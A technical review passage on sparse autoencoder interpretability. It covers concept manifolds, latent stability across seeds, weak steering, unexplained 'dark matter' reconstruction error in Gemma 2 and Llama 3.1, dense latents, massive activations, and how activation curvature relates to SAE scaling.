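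Bhalla and colleagues fit the model by finding the couplings that best predict each latent from all the others, with a penalty on large couplings. This avoids normalising the model exactly, which would require a sum over every possible on/off pattern of the latents. They then use a community-detection algorithm to group strongly coupled latents, ignoring the sign of the coupling. Finally, they apply PCA to each group and look for a sharp drop in explained variance after the first few components, which would suggest a low-dimensional shape.

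The signs of the couplings show how the SAE represents the manifold. In capture, a few latents fire together at every point, so their couplings are positive. In shattering, one latent's firing tends to exclude the others, so the couplings are negative. A diluted group has positive couplings between latents for the same region and negative couplings between latents for distant regions.

This test could misjudge a ReLU SAE. In the four-latent solution for a circle, the right-pointing and left-pointing latents never fire together, so their coupling is negative even though the four latents capture the circle perfectly. The group would look diluted if judged by signs alone. Bhalla and colleagues also consider group size, which helps, but the group has four latents, twice the circle's ambient dimension.

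They compared couplings with four other similarity measures, using the three leading latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). A good measure should give high similarity within a concept and low similarity between concepts. Couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the concepts most cleanly. Cosine similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, and correlation between latent values both failed to separate them.

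The comparison involves only nine latents, which Bhalla and colleagues picked using labels, so the task is much easier than searching a whole dictionary. Engels and colleagues grouped the latents in a whole SAE by how often they fired together and found nothing interesting, although they used a cruder measure. Conditional co-activation also did about as well as the Ising model, so the reasons to prefer the Ising model are mainly theoretical.

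The full search gives stronger support. Bhalla and colleagues ran it on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, and found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. They also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. This is the kind of discovery that people hope to get from SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues present the method as a way to generate hypotheses.

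They warn that this kind of recovery is unreliable. Some latents respond to several concepts, which blurs the firing patterns, and a grouping can only be as good as the tiling it starts from. The most faithful pictures of the day and colour manifolds came from projecting activations onto the span of the group's decoder directions, not from the latents' own values. The group therefore identifies the right subspace, but seeing the shape properly requires the original activations. Goodfire is working on architectures designed to find manifolds directly, and a later section covers SAEs that select whole blocks of directions.

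### Whether geometry explains unstable dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared across seeds. This weakens the case that latents are the variables a model uses.

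Manifolds could explain why separate training runs learn different latents, because different sets of latents can represent the same circle equally well. A plane has no unique pair of axes, so if the circle is evenly filled, rotating the four-latent solution by any angle doesn't change the loss. A tiling can likewise start at any point on the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues support this by comparing the SAEs they trained on Llama. The decoder directions matched poorly between SAEs, and so did the latents' responses to random text. The latents' responses to points on a single manifold matched strongly. But these SAEs differed in design as well as initialisation, and any two SAEs that reconstruct a manifold accurately should match to some extent in how they represent its shape.

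Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer partial support in a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent had a counterpart in the other SAEs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and nearly a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. But the subspace spanned by the unstable latents in one run closely matched the subspace spanned by those in other runs.

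They then showed that ambiguity within a subspace can cause this. They created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of the features in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but the latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

However, this result does not establish a link to concept manifolds. The subspace of unstable latents in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable latents. A weekday circle needs two dimensions and Haiku's character count needs about six, so this subspace is far too large to be one manifold. It could contain many, but Gerasimov and colleagues did not look for any.

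The unstable latents don't resemble pieces of continuous concepts either. They fire less than half as often as stable ones, and their automatic descriptions mostly concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Removing unstable latents also damaged reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. If common concepts such as dates and numbers caused most of the instability, removing unstable latents should do more damage.

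The choice of SAE also has a large effect on the same GPT-2 activations:

| SAE design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The geometry is the same in every row, but instability almost disappears with an L1 penalty. On an even circle, every rotation of the latents would have the same L1 penalty, so rotational freedom alone would leave L1 SAEs unstable too. Real manifolds are uneven, and an L1 penalty may fix the latents to the densest points. The L1 SAE also reconstructs less of the activation, so it may omit the parts that are hardest to reproduce. In either case, the training objective matters at least as much for stability as the shape of the concepts.

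Cosine similarity can also fail to detect rotation. If two copies of the four-latent solution lie in the same plane, one rotated relative to the other, every latent in one copy is within 45 degrees of a latent in the other. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, just above the threshold, so all four latents would count as matched at any rotation. By the same reasoning, a random rotation of a basis in six dimensions, with two latents per dimension, would leave about half of the latents matched. Small manifolds would therefore contribute little to the published instability figures even if their latents rotated freely. This also suggests that the unstable latents in the artificial plane extended outside it, because latents spread around the plane should have matched.

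Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the related intuition that latents in crowded regions of the dictionary would be less stable because the SAE would be free to rotate their directions. Using three seeds on Pythia-70M, they found instead that more crowded latents reappeared more often. Crowding, measured as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours, was the best single predictor of stability, with an AUC of 0.816, where 0.5 is chance.

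To check whether crowded latents simply have more chances to match by accident, Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fire. The activation values of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across seeds, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. If the circle's concept is rare in the text, the second-best match between two rotated copies of the four-latent solution would have a correlation of at least 0.32. Most of the matched latents in Pythia are therefore probably not rotated versions of one another. A fine tiling, in which neighbours hardly ever fire together, could still fit these results.

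Instability also has several causes unrelated to manifolds, including limited training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), the share of latents that closely matched a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations rose from 2 per cent with 5 million training tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at the smaller token counts. More data doesn't remove the problem entirely, since Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8 per cent of latents unstable after 10 billion tokens.

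*Aligned Training* (2026) improved consistency across seeds by forcing each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to have a dot product of 1. Ordinary training does not constrain this dot product, and for many latents the two vectors end up nearly perpendicular.

Dictionary size may also affect stability across seeds, though the results conflict. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that 91.8 per cent of latents matched across seeds in SAEs with 512 latents, 87.0 per cent with 4,096 and 54.5 per cent with 32,768. The largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents, which tends to reduce stability. Gerasimov and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had fewer unstable latents at layer 4 of GPT-2, but many more at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

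Ambiguity within a shared subspace can thus make latents unstable, and unstable latents in GPT-2 share a reproducible region. It is still a conjecture that curved concepts create this ambiguity. One could test it by training SAEs with many seeds, finding the latents for a known manifold such as colour in each SAE, and checking whether these latents span the same subspace across seeds even when the individual latents differ.

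### Whether geometry explains weak steering

Bhalla and colleagues attribute weak steering to edits that push the activation off its manifold. Dilution also weakens steering, since a single latent covers only part of the manifold.

There is good evidence that steering off the curve makes a model's outputs less natural. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far a model's output distributions were from natural ones during steering, and summed these distances along the path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the fitted curve and 0.93 along a straight line. For ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. Across four tasks, the total was on average 2.8 times as large along the straight line. They also searched for activations that would produce natural outputs, and the paths they found followed the weekday curve more closely than a straight line did. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result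 from steering a language model's estimate of the mean of a distribution.

Neither experiment used SAE latents, and there is less evidence about steering with single latents. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) tried to make a model acknowledge ambiguity in 33 cases. Steering with one SAE latent had a substantial effect in 10 cases and steering with five did in 16, although each had at least some effect in 20. The five latents covered different behaviours, such as hedging and checking, so the gain does not necessarily come from reassembling a manifold.

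*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) improved steering on several tasks by adding latents similar to those already selected. We would expect this if SAEs divide concepts among neighbouring latents, but ordinary feature splitting would have the same effect.

Crowding may also make a latent more effective for steering. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a latent with close neighbours could change whether a model refused a request at a much lower steering strength than an isolated one. The proposed reason is that pushing along one direction also affects nearby ones. If so, a latent from a finely tiled manifold might be easy to steer with but imprecise.

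Curvature also can't explain why SAE latents do worse than other straight-line methods. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) responded to a comparison in which SAEs lost to a method that adds the difference between two average activations, which also moves activations in a straight line. The paper closed most of the gap by choosing latents by their effect on the model's output rather than by the text that activates them, without using any information about manifolds.

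## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues analysed missed between 11 and 15 per cent of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. This missing part, which researchers call "dark matter", could consist of rare features that a larger SAE would learn, structure that no sparse sum of directions can represent, or mistakes that the SAE introduces. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear map of the activation predicts roughly half of the error. The other half, the nonlinear error, hardly shrinks in some layers as SAEs get larger. Curved features don't necessarily cause this nonlinear error, because an ordinary one-dimensional feature can also produce it, and a circle that an SAE misses completely produces only linear error.

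### The error floor

If all the missing variance came from rare features, a large enough SAE would eventually remove it. Gao and colleagues found signs that it would not. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula for the error of an SAE with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

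The first term shrinks as the SAE grows, but the second doesn't depend on $n$, so it acts as a floor. $L$ is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation, so it is roughly the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

With the fitted values $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$, the floor is about 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.18 for 128. An SAE with 128 active latents would leave about 18 per cent of the variance unexplained however many latents it had in total. If it had 16 million, the formula gives a total error of about 0.23, and three-quarters of that is the floor.

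Gao and colleagues were not sure that there should be an error floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure. Unstructured noise would be the extreme case, because adding latents would barely reduce the error on it. However, the floor is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and the formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the size of the activation.

A floor matters most to people who want a complete account of a network. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives that aim less priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards research likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

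### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE reconstruction error directly. They used 329 public SAEs from two collections, Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and discarded each passage's first 200 tokens, because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

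The reconstruction error is $e = x - \hat{x}$. The first regression uses a linear probe to predict the error's squared length, $\|e\|^2$, from the activation $x$. The probe explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in most layers, but less in the first few and the last few. Simpler predictors, such as token identity, activation length or the number of active latents, did much worse except in the earliest layers, where token identity did best.

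The second regression predicts the whole error vector $e$ from the activation $x$ with a linear map $B$. Its $R^2$ ranged from 15 to 72 per cent, and was lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents. The regression splits the error into a linear error $Bx$ and a nonlinear error $e - Bx$. The map $B$ must recover information that the SAE leaves out, as well as correcting for shrinkage (Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the activations). If it only corrected for shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

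To measure what remains after both the SAE and the linear map have done their best, Engels and colleagues define

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx)$$

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear FVU (fraction of variance unexplained) stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew, provided that L0 stayed the same. Larger SAEs had less total error, but almost all of the reduction came from the linear part. Raising L0, so that more latents fired, did reduce the nonlinear part. At the other layers examined in detail (5 and 19 in the 2B model, 9 and 31 in the 9B model), nonlinear FVU seemed to fall somewhat as the number of latents grew, although there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure.

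SAEs of every size reconstruct the same tokens poorly. A small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicts much of the variation in a larger SAE's errors. On a sample of 100 tokens from layer 20, the linear error shrank as SAE width increased, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same, both on average and on most individual tokens.

Engels and colleagues also extrapolated these trends to larger SAEs. Their curve for total error levels off above the line for nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain however wide the SAE became. This is odd if linear error consists of features that a wider SAE could learn. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers one possible reason. It derives conditions under which no small change to the latents' values would improve the loss, and finds that a missing feature can satisfy them if it varies widely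 enough while an existing latent is inactive. A stronger sparsity penalty makes these conditions easier to satisfy. An SAE could therefore reach a stable solution that leaves an ordinary feature in its error.

### Unlearned features, dense activity and introduced error

To explain these patterns, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part:

$$x = \sum_i w_i\, y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

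Each $y_i$ is a fixed direction and each $w_i$ is its strength. The dense part is anything that doesn't fit in a low-dimensional flat subspace, such as random noise or the magnitude-coded features that Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks. Suppose an SAE learns the $m$ most common features, but not perfectly. Its error then has three sources:

$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i>m} w_i\, y_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

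The error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) comes from features it hasn't learned, dense activity, and the error it introduces by getting the directions or strengths of learned features slightly wrong. Engels and colleagues suggest that the first two make up most of the linear error, while the third makes up most of the nonlinear error. This would explain why the linear error shrinks as the SAE gets wider and the nonlinear error doesn't.

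Nobody knows the true features in a real activation, so they tested the idea on activations whose contents they controlled. They took the output of a Gemma Scope SAE and treated it as a new activation, which is by construction a sparse sum of known directions. They then ran it back through the same SAE. Switching off some latents imitated unlearned features, adding random noise to the input imitated dense activity, and adding noise to the output imitated introduced error. Finally, they estimated the amounts of dense and introduced error using only the regressions:

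| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated dense part | Correlation with estimated introduced part |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method separates the two well under these favourable conditions. The noise added to the output was independent of the activation, whereas a real SAE's errors depend on it, and a linear map can predict some of them, such as those caused by shrinkage. The method also failed when the activations were built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even without noise, the share of variance that the SAE and the linear map explained together changed with the number of missing features, when it should have stayed constant. The test therefore works only because of some property that real SAE directions have and random ones lack.

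### What a circle adds to the error

The synthetic activations contained curved features only as an SAE had already represented them, so the test provides little evidence about how a feature manifold would show up. The case of a circle can be worked out by hand, and the example below is an illustration, not a measurement from any model.

A curved feature can cause error that is entirely linear in the activation. One example is a feature whose points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin, in a plane that no other feature uses. If the SAE misses the circle entirely, the error is the part of the activation that lies in that plane. Projecting onto a plane is a linear map, so $B$ recovers the error exactly.

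Now suppose that the SAE has four latents in the plane, pointing right, left, up and down, and that only one can fire. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction, the best reconstruction has length $\cos\varphi$ and misses the point by $\sin\varphi$. Since $\varphi$ runs from -45 to 45 degrees, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sin^2\varphi] = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.18$$

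The SAE loses 18 per cent of the circle's variance. By symmetry, the best linear prediction of the error is a constant times $x$, and that constant is also 0.18. The prediction accounts for $0.18^2$, or about 0.033, of the circle's variance, which is 18 per cent of what the SAE lost. The other 82 per cent of the loss is nonlinear.

The same circle can cause linear or nonlinear error, depending on how much of it the SAE has learned. With 24 evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, the error falls to about 0.6 per cent of the variance, nearly all of it nonlinear. Finer tiling therefore reduces the total error but makes a larger share of it nonlinear. If larger SAEs tiled circles more finely, nonlinear FVU should fall as they grow. It stays constant, which is a reason to doubt that such tiling explains it. Circles could still contribute if larger SAEs use their extra latents for other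 features.

A linear feature can also cause nonlinear error. Suppose a feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its latent reproduces the strength exactly above 0.5 but doesn't fire below that. The error rises with the strength up to 0.5, then drops to zero. A linear prediction from the strength explains only 20 per cent of the variance in this error. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents have thresholds of this kind, although they may be lower than 0.5. We would expect a nonlinear encoder's errors to be a nonlinear function of the activation whatever the shape of the features, so nonlinear error doesn't prove that the features are nonlinear.

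### How linear and nonlinear error differ

If the two parts of the error come from different sources, they should behave differently in other tests. Engels and colleagues tried three.

They first applied the probe for squared length to each part separately. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$ along a unit direction $y_i$, a probe equal to $\sum_i s_i y_i$ returns the squared length exactly. The probe worked almost perfectly on whole activations, but noticeably less well on nonlinear error than on linear error. This suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features that the SAE has yet to learn.

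Engels and colleagues see the near-perfect score for whole activations as reassuring evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The score is weaker evidence that features are one-dimensional, because some curved features would also score highly. On a cone like the one the weekday activations formed, the distance along the axis determines the vector's length, wherever the point lies around the circle.

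"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" also describes training one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error of a layer-20 SAE for Gemma 2 9B. That original SAE, which has about 16,000 latents, was chosen because its linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size. After roughly 100 million tokens, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.54 for the SAE trained on linear error and 0.59 for the one trained on nonlinear error. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a description of each of 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used the description to predict which text would activate the latent. It did about 5 percentage points better on the latents from linear error.

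Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The second SAE did badly on both linear and nonlinear error, whereas one might expect it to do well on linear error if that were mostly unlearned features and nonlinear error were mostly SAE mistakes. Either much of the linear error is dense, or the features in it are too rare or too weak for an SAE of that size to find. An SAE can also learn regular mistakes as though they were features, which would narrow the gap by improving its results on nonlinear error.

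The third test measured how much each part of the error affects the model's predictions. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raises the model's cross-entropy loss, meaning that it predicts the next token less well. Engels and colleagues added back either the linear or the nonlinear error and measured how much of this increase it reversed. Each part lowered the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for linear error. Nonlinear error may be partly an artefact of the SAE, but leaving it out still worsens the model's predictions.

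In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) narrowed what the SAE has to learn. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. If linear error comes largely from features that have no latent, an SAE that can devote all its latents to medicine should leave less linear error. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the matching Gemma Scope SAEs. The remaining error was smaller, and a larger share of it was nonlinear.

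This fits the view that linear error contains unlearned features. O'Neill and colleagues go further and conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. That seems too strong, because the nonlinear error remains and an SAE can have little linear error while still representing a feature badly, as with the 24-latent circle.

### Attempts to reduce nonlinear error

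An SAE's one-pass encoder may choose latents badly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the encoders of several Gemma Scope SAEs with gradient pursuit, which selects latents one at a time and adjusts their values as it goes. They kept the decoders and used the same number of latents for each activation as the original SAE had. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but nonlinear FVU barely changed. They suspect that gradient pursuit mainly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

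A poor choice of latents is therefore unlikely to cause most of the nonlinear error, at least with these decoders. Nonlinear error can remain even when the choice is perfect. In the example of the circle with four latents, the best single latent already fires, and the error comes from having only four directions and using one at a time.

Using information from earlier in the network was more successful. In Gemma 2 9B, the activation after each layer is the previous layer's activation plus the outputs of the layer's attention heads and feed-forward network. Each of these has its own Gemma Scope SAE. Linear maps from the reconstructions of these earlier components predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error at layer 20, and between 6 and 10 per cent of the total error. Most of the error remains unexplained, but this could help researchers who trace computations from one SAE to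 the next, as they currently have to treat the error as an unexplained term.

The layer-20 SAE's reconstruction predicted 50 per cent of its nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this result is partly circular, because they calculate nonlinear error by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation.

*ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable component from the activations, trains the SAE on the remainder, and then rebuilds the full activation. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained only 70 to 83 per cent of the variance in the remainder, and after rebuilding they explained less of the original activation than ordinary SAEs did. Yet when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once, the model's predictions worsened less than with ordinary SAEs. Engels and colleagues found that the size of the error was a fair guide to its harm when they compared parts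 of one SAE's error at a single layer, but size is evidently less reliable for comparing different designs across several layers.

### Whether SAE errors are pathological

In 2024, before the dark matter study, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors seemed worse than random ones. In GPT-2 small, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. He called the SAE errors pathological. If he was right, SAEs were systematically losing information the model uses, and reducing the squared error further might not fix this.

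The result of comparing an SAE's error with a random perturbation depends on how the random direction is chosen. GPT-2's activations vary far more along some directions than others. A direction chosen uniformly from all 768 dimensions points mostly to where activations vary little, and the model may not be very sensitive to it. An SAE's error is more likely to lie along directions that the model uses.

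Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tried a fairer comparison the same year. They moved the activation towards another one, either real or randomly generated with the same mean and covariance as real activations. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this also subtracts part of the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. An SAE's error doesn't necessarily subtract the original activation, so the comparison was still unfair.

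Lee and Heimersheim solved this by adding the difference between two other activations to the original. They tried both real activations and random ones with matching covariance, and got similar results. They used KL divergence to measure how much each change affected the model's predictions. Over about 2 million tokens, the new baseline changed the predictions roughly as much as the SAE's error did, although the gap varied considerably from layer to layer. At layer 6, the two effects were nearly equal for SAEs with a wide range of L0.

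This explains most of the puzzle, but it also suggests a shortcoming in SAEs. If an SAE left out only irrelevant detail, its errors should do less damage than a typical shift of the same size between activations, but these SAEs' errors did about as much. The result agrees with the later finding in Gemma 2 9B that both parts of the error do harm in proportion to their size. Lee and Heimersheim tested only GPT-2 small and mostly report averages, so occasional very harmful errors could still exist.

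Some evidence also suggests that reconstructions lack a property of real activations. Heimersheim had proposed that real activations sit on plateaus, where a small change in any direction barely affects the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding SAE latents together. GPT-2 responded differently to a random "bag of SAE latents" than to a real activation. Matching the statistics and geometry of real combinations of latents made the artificial activations more realistic, but they still had no plateaus. A list of active latents, even one with realistic statistics, therefore leaves out something that affects the model's computation. The experiment doesn't show whether the missing information is curvature, the exact strengths of the latents, or something else.

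### Latents that fire on many tokens

Engels and colleagues' model of dark matter includes a dense part, which they inferred from regressions without identifying what it contains. Latents that fire unusually often show what some dense activity might look like. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some researchers had treated such latents as a training fault and added penalties to remove them.

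Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a layer 25 SAE from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The density must therefore come from the activations.

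Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Latent values cannot be negative, so each pair represents a single line through the origin, with one latent for each side. A variable that is always present and can take either sign is a poor fit for an SAE because it needs two latents and fills one of the few active slots on almost every token.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes:

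- Position latents follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Context-binding latents seem to stand for different ideas in different texts.
- Nullspace latents lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and some of them control how confident the prediction is.
- Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens that start with the same letter.
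- Meaningful-word latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.
- PCA latents reconstruct the direction of greatest variance.

Context-binding latents are a particular problem for the idea that each latent has one meaning. In one text, a pair of these latents appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with the pairs that worked best and used a language model to judge which side of the pair each continuation resembled. The judge rated 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when given examples from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may store whichever idea is currently active, like a register, though they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe.

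Sun and colleagues identified the position latents by checking whether the activation's component along a latent's direction rises or falls with distance. The full representation could be a curve, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count, and this test would miss it.

The study explains less than half of the dense latents. Some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and even where dense features are real, the latents may span the right subspace without matching the individual features. The study also covers only dense activity that SAEs capture, so it doesn't show what is left in the error, though it makes a dense part there more plausible. If a model represents position, confidence and current topic on nearly every token, it could also represent many weaker signals of the same kind that an SAE has too few active latents to capture.

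### One direction that hides the error

In some models, a single direction makes the total reconstruction error nearly meaningless, so dividing that error into parts is not useful. A few tokens, often just the first in a text, have activations far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these activations can put most of a layer's variance along its first principal component. SAEs reconstruct that component almost perfectly, so the reported error looks small even if they reconstruct the other directions poorly.

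If the component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE makes almost no error along it, the FVU for everything else is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten models and found this formula accurate to within 0.2 per cent. Applying it to their values of $w_1$ gives the factors below for the Gemma and Llama models. The factor for Qwen is the one they measured.

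| Model | Share of variance in one direction | Error elsewhere, relative to the reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 3.3 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 4.6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 32 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 890 times |

The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models, SAEs missed between 12 and 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

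This probably doesn't undermine the dark matter results for Llama 3.1 8B, because leaving out the first token reduces the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent, and Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens. It is less clear how much of the effect remains in Gemma 2 after leaving out the same tokens. If much of it remains, the published FVU values understate how badly SAEs reconstruct the rest of the activation.

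Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the remaining error by 33.9 per cent in Qwen, but by only 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models tested. So massive activations distort the measurement of the error more than they cause it. The geometry of the layers, including their curvature, is the next possible cause to examine.

Delisle and Tan's results also help explain why retrained SAEs learn different latents. Under TopK, an SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction from one latent that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. Different runs learn different combinations. In GPT-2, only 6.4 per cent of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions had a match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty raised this to 94.9 per cent and changed L0 and the error outside the dominant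 direction by less than 1 per cent. Much of the instability among these latents therefore came from a single straight direction and can be explained without a curved feature.

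## How reconstruction error follows geometry across the layers of Gemma 2

SAEs of the same size reconstruct some layers of a language model better than others, and extra latents help more at some layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of each layer's activations. Across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they found that extra latents reduce reconstruction error more slowly where the activations appear more curved. The correlation is very strong, but it comes from one family of models, and the measure of curvature could also respond to noise or to the number of features active at once.

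### Why flat pieces miss a curved surface

An SAE combines fixed directions, so each set of active latents covers a flat piece of space. Take an arc of a circle of radius 1 and approximate it with the tangent line at its midpoint. A point at an angle $\theta$ from the midpoint misses the line by

$$1-\cos\theta \approx \frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

At the end of a 30-degree arc, $\theta$ is 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians, and the gap is 0.034. Halving the arc cuts the gap to about a quarter, 0.0086. The gap is a second-order residual, meaning it grows with the square of the distance from the midpoint. On a curve with curvature $\kappa$ (the inverse of its radius), the gap at a distance $s$ along the curve is about $\kappa s^2/2$.

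Using more pieces makes each one smaller, but how much smaller depends on the surface's intrinsic dimension $d$. If $N$ pieces cover the surface, the width of each is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, so

$$\text{squared error} \;\propto\; \kappa^2\, N^{-4/d}$$

With single points instead of flat pieces, the squared error falls only as $N^{-2/d}$. *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (Canas, Poggio and Rosasco, 2012) extends this classical result to manifolds.

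Adding flat pieces therefore reduces the error more slowly when the surface has more dimensions, and greater curvature makes the error larger for any given number of pieces. Doubling the number of pieces removes 94 per cent of the squared error on a curve, but only 13 per cent on a surface with 20 dimensions. The formula is only a rough guide to SAEs, because $n$ latents can combine into far more than $n$ flat pieces.

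Zaher and colleagues go further, arguing that when few latents are active, curvature leaves an error that no number of latents can remove. This seems too strong, because the error shrinks towards zero as the pieces get smaller. Gao and colleagues had already noted that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active latent. In practice the difference may not matter much. Halving the width of every piece in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many pieces, so the error could seem impossible to remove in any SAE that anyone can train.

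### A scaling law for each layer

Zaher and colleagues used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, 312 for the 26 layers of the 2B model and 532 for the 42 layers of the 9B model. At each layer they fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 without its floor, which can take the form

$$L = C\,k^{-b}\,n^{-\alpha(k)}, \qquad \alpha(k) = p + q\log k$$

where $L$ is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation, $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the L0. The fit gives each layer its own constants $C$, $b$, $p$ and $q$. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast extra latents reduce the error.

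Quadrupling the number of latents reduces the error by 27 per cent when the exponent is 0.23, and by 15 per cent when it is 0.12.

Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, about 16,000 latents and either 65,000 (2B) or 130,000 (9B), so the exponent is essentially the slope between two points. At an L0 of 50, the exponent starts high in the first layers, falls to a low in the middle of the network and rises again to a peak about five-sixths of the way through. The peak is within about 0.03 of GPT-4's exponent at the same relative depth, which is 0.181.

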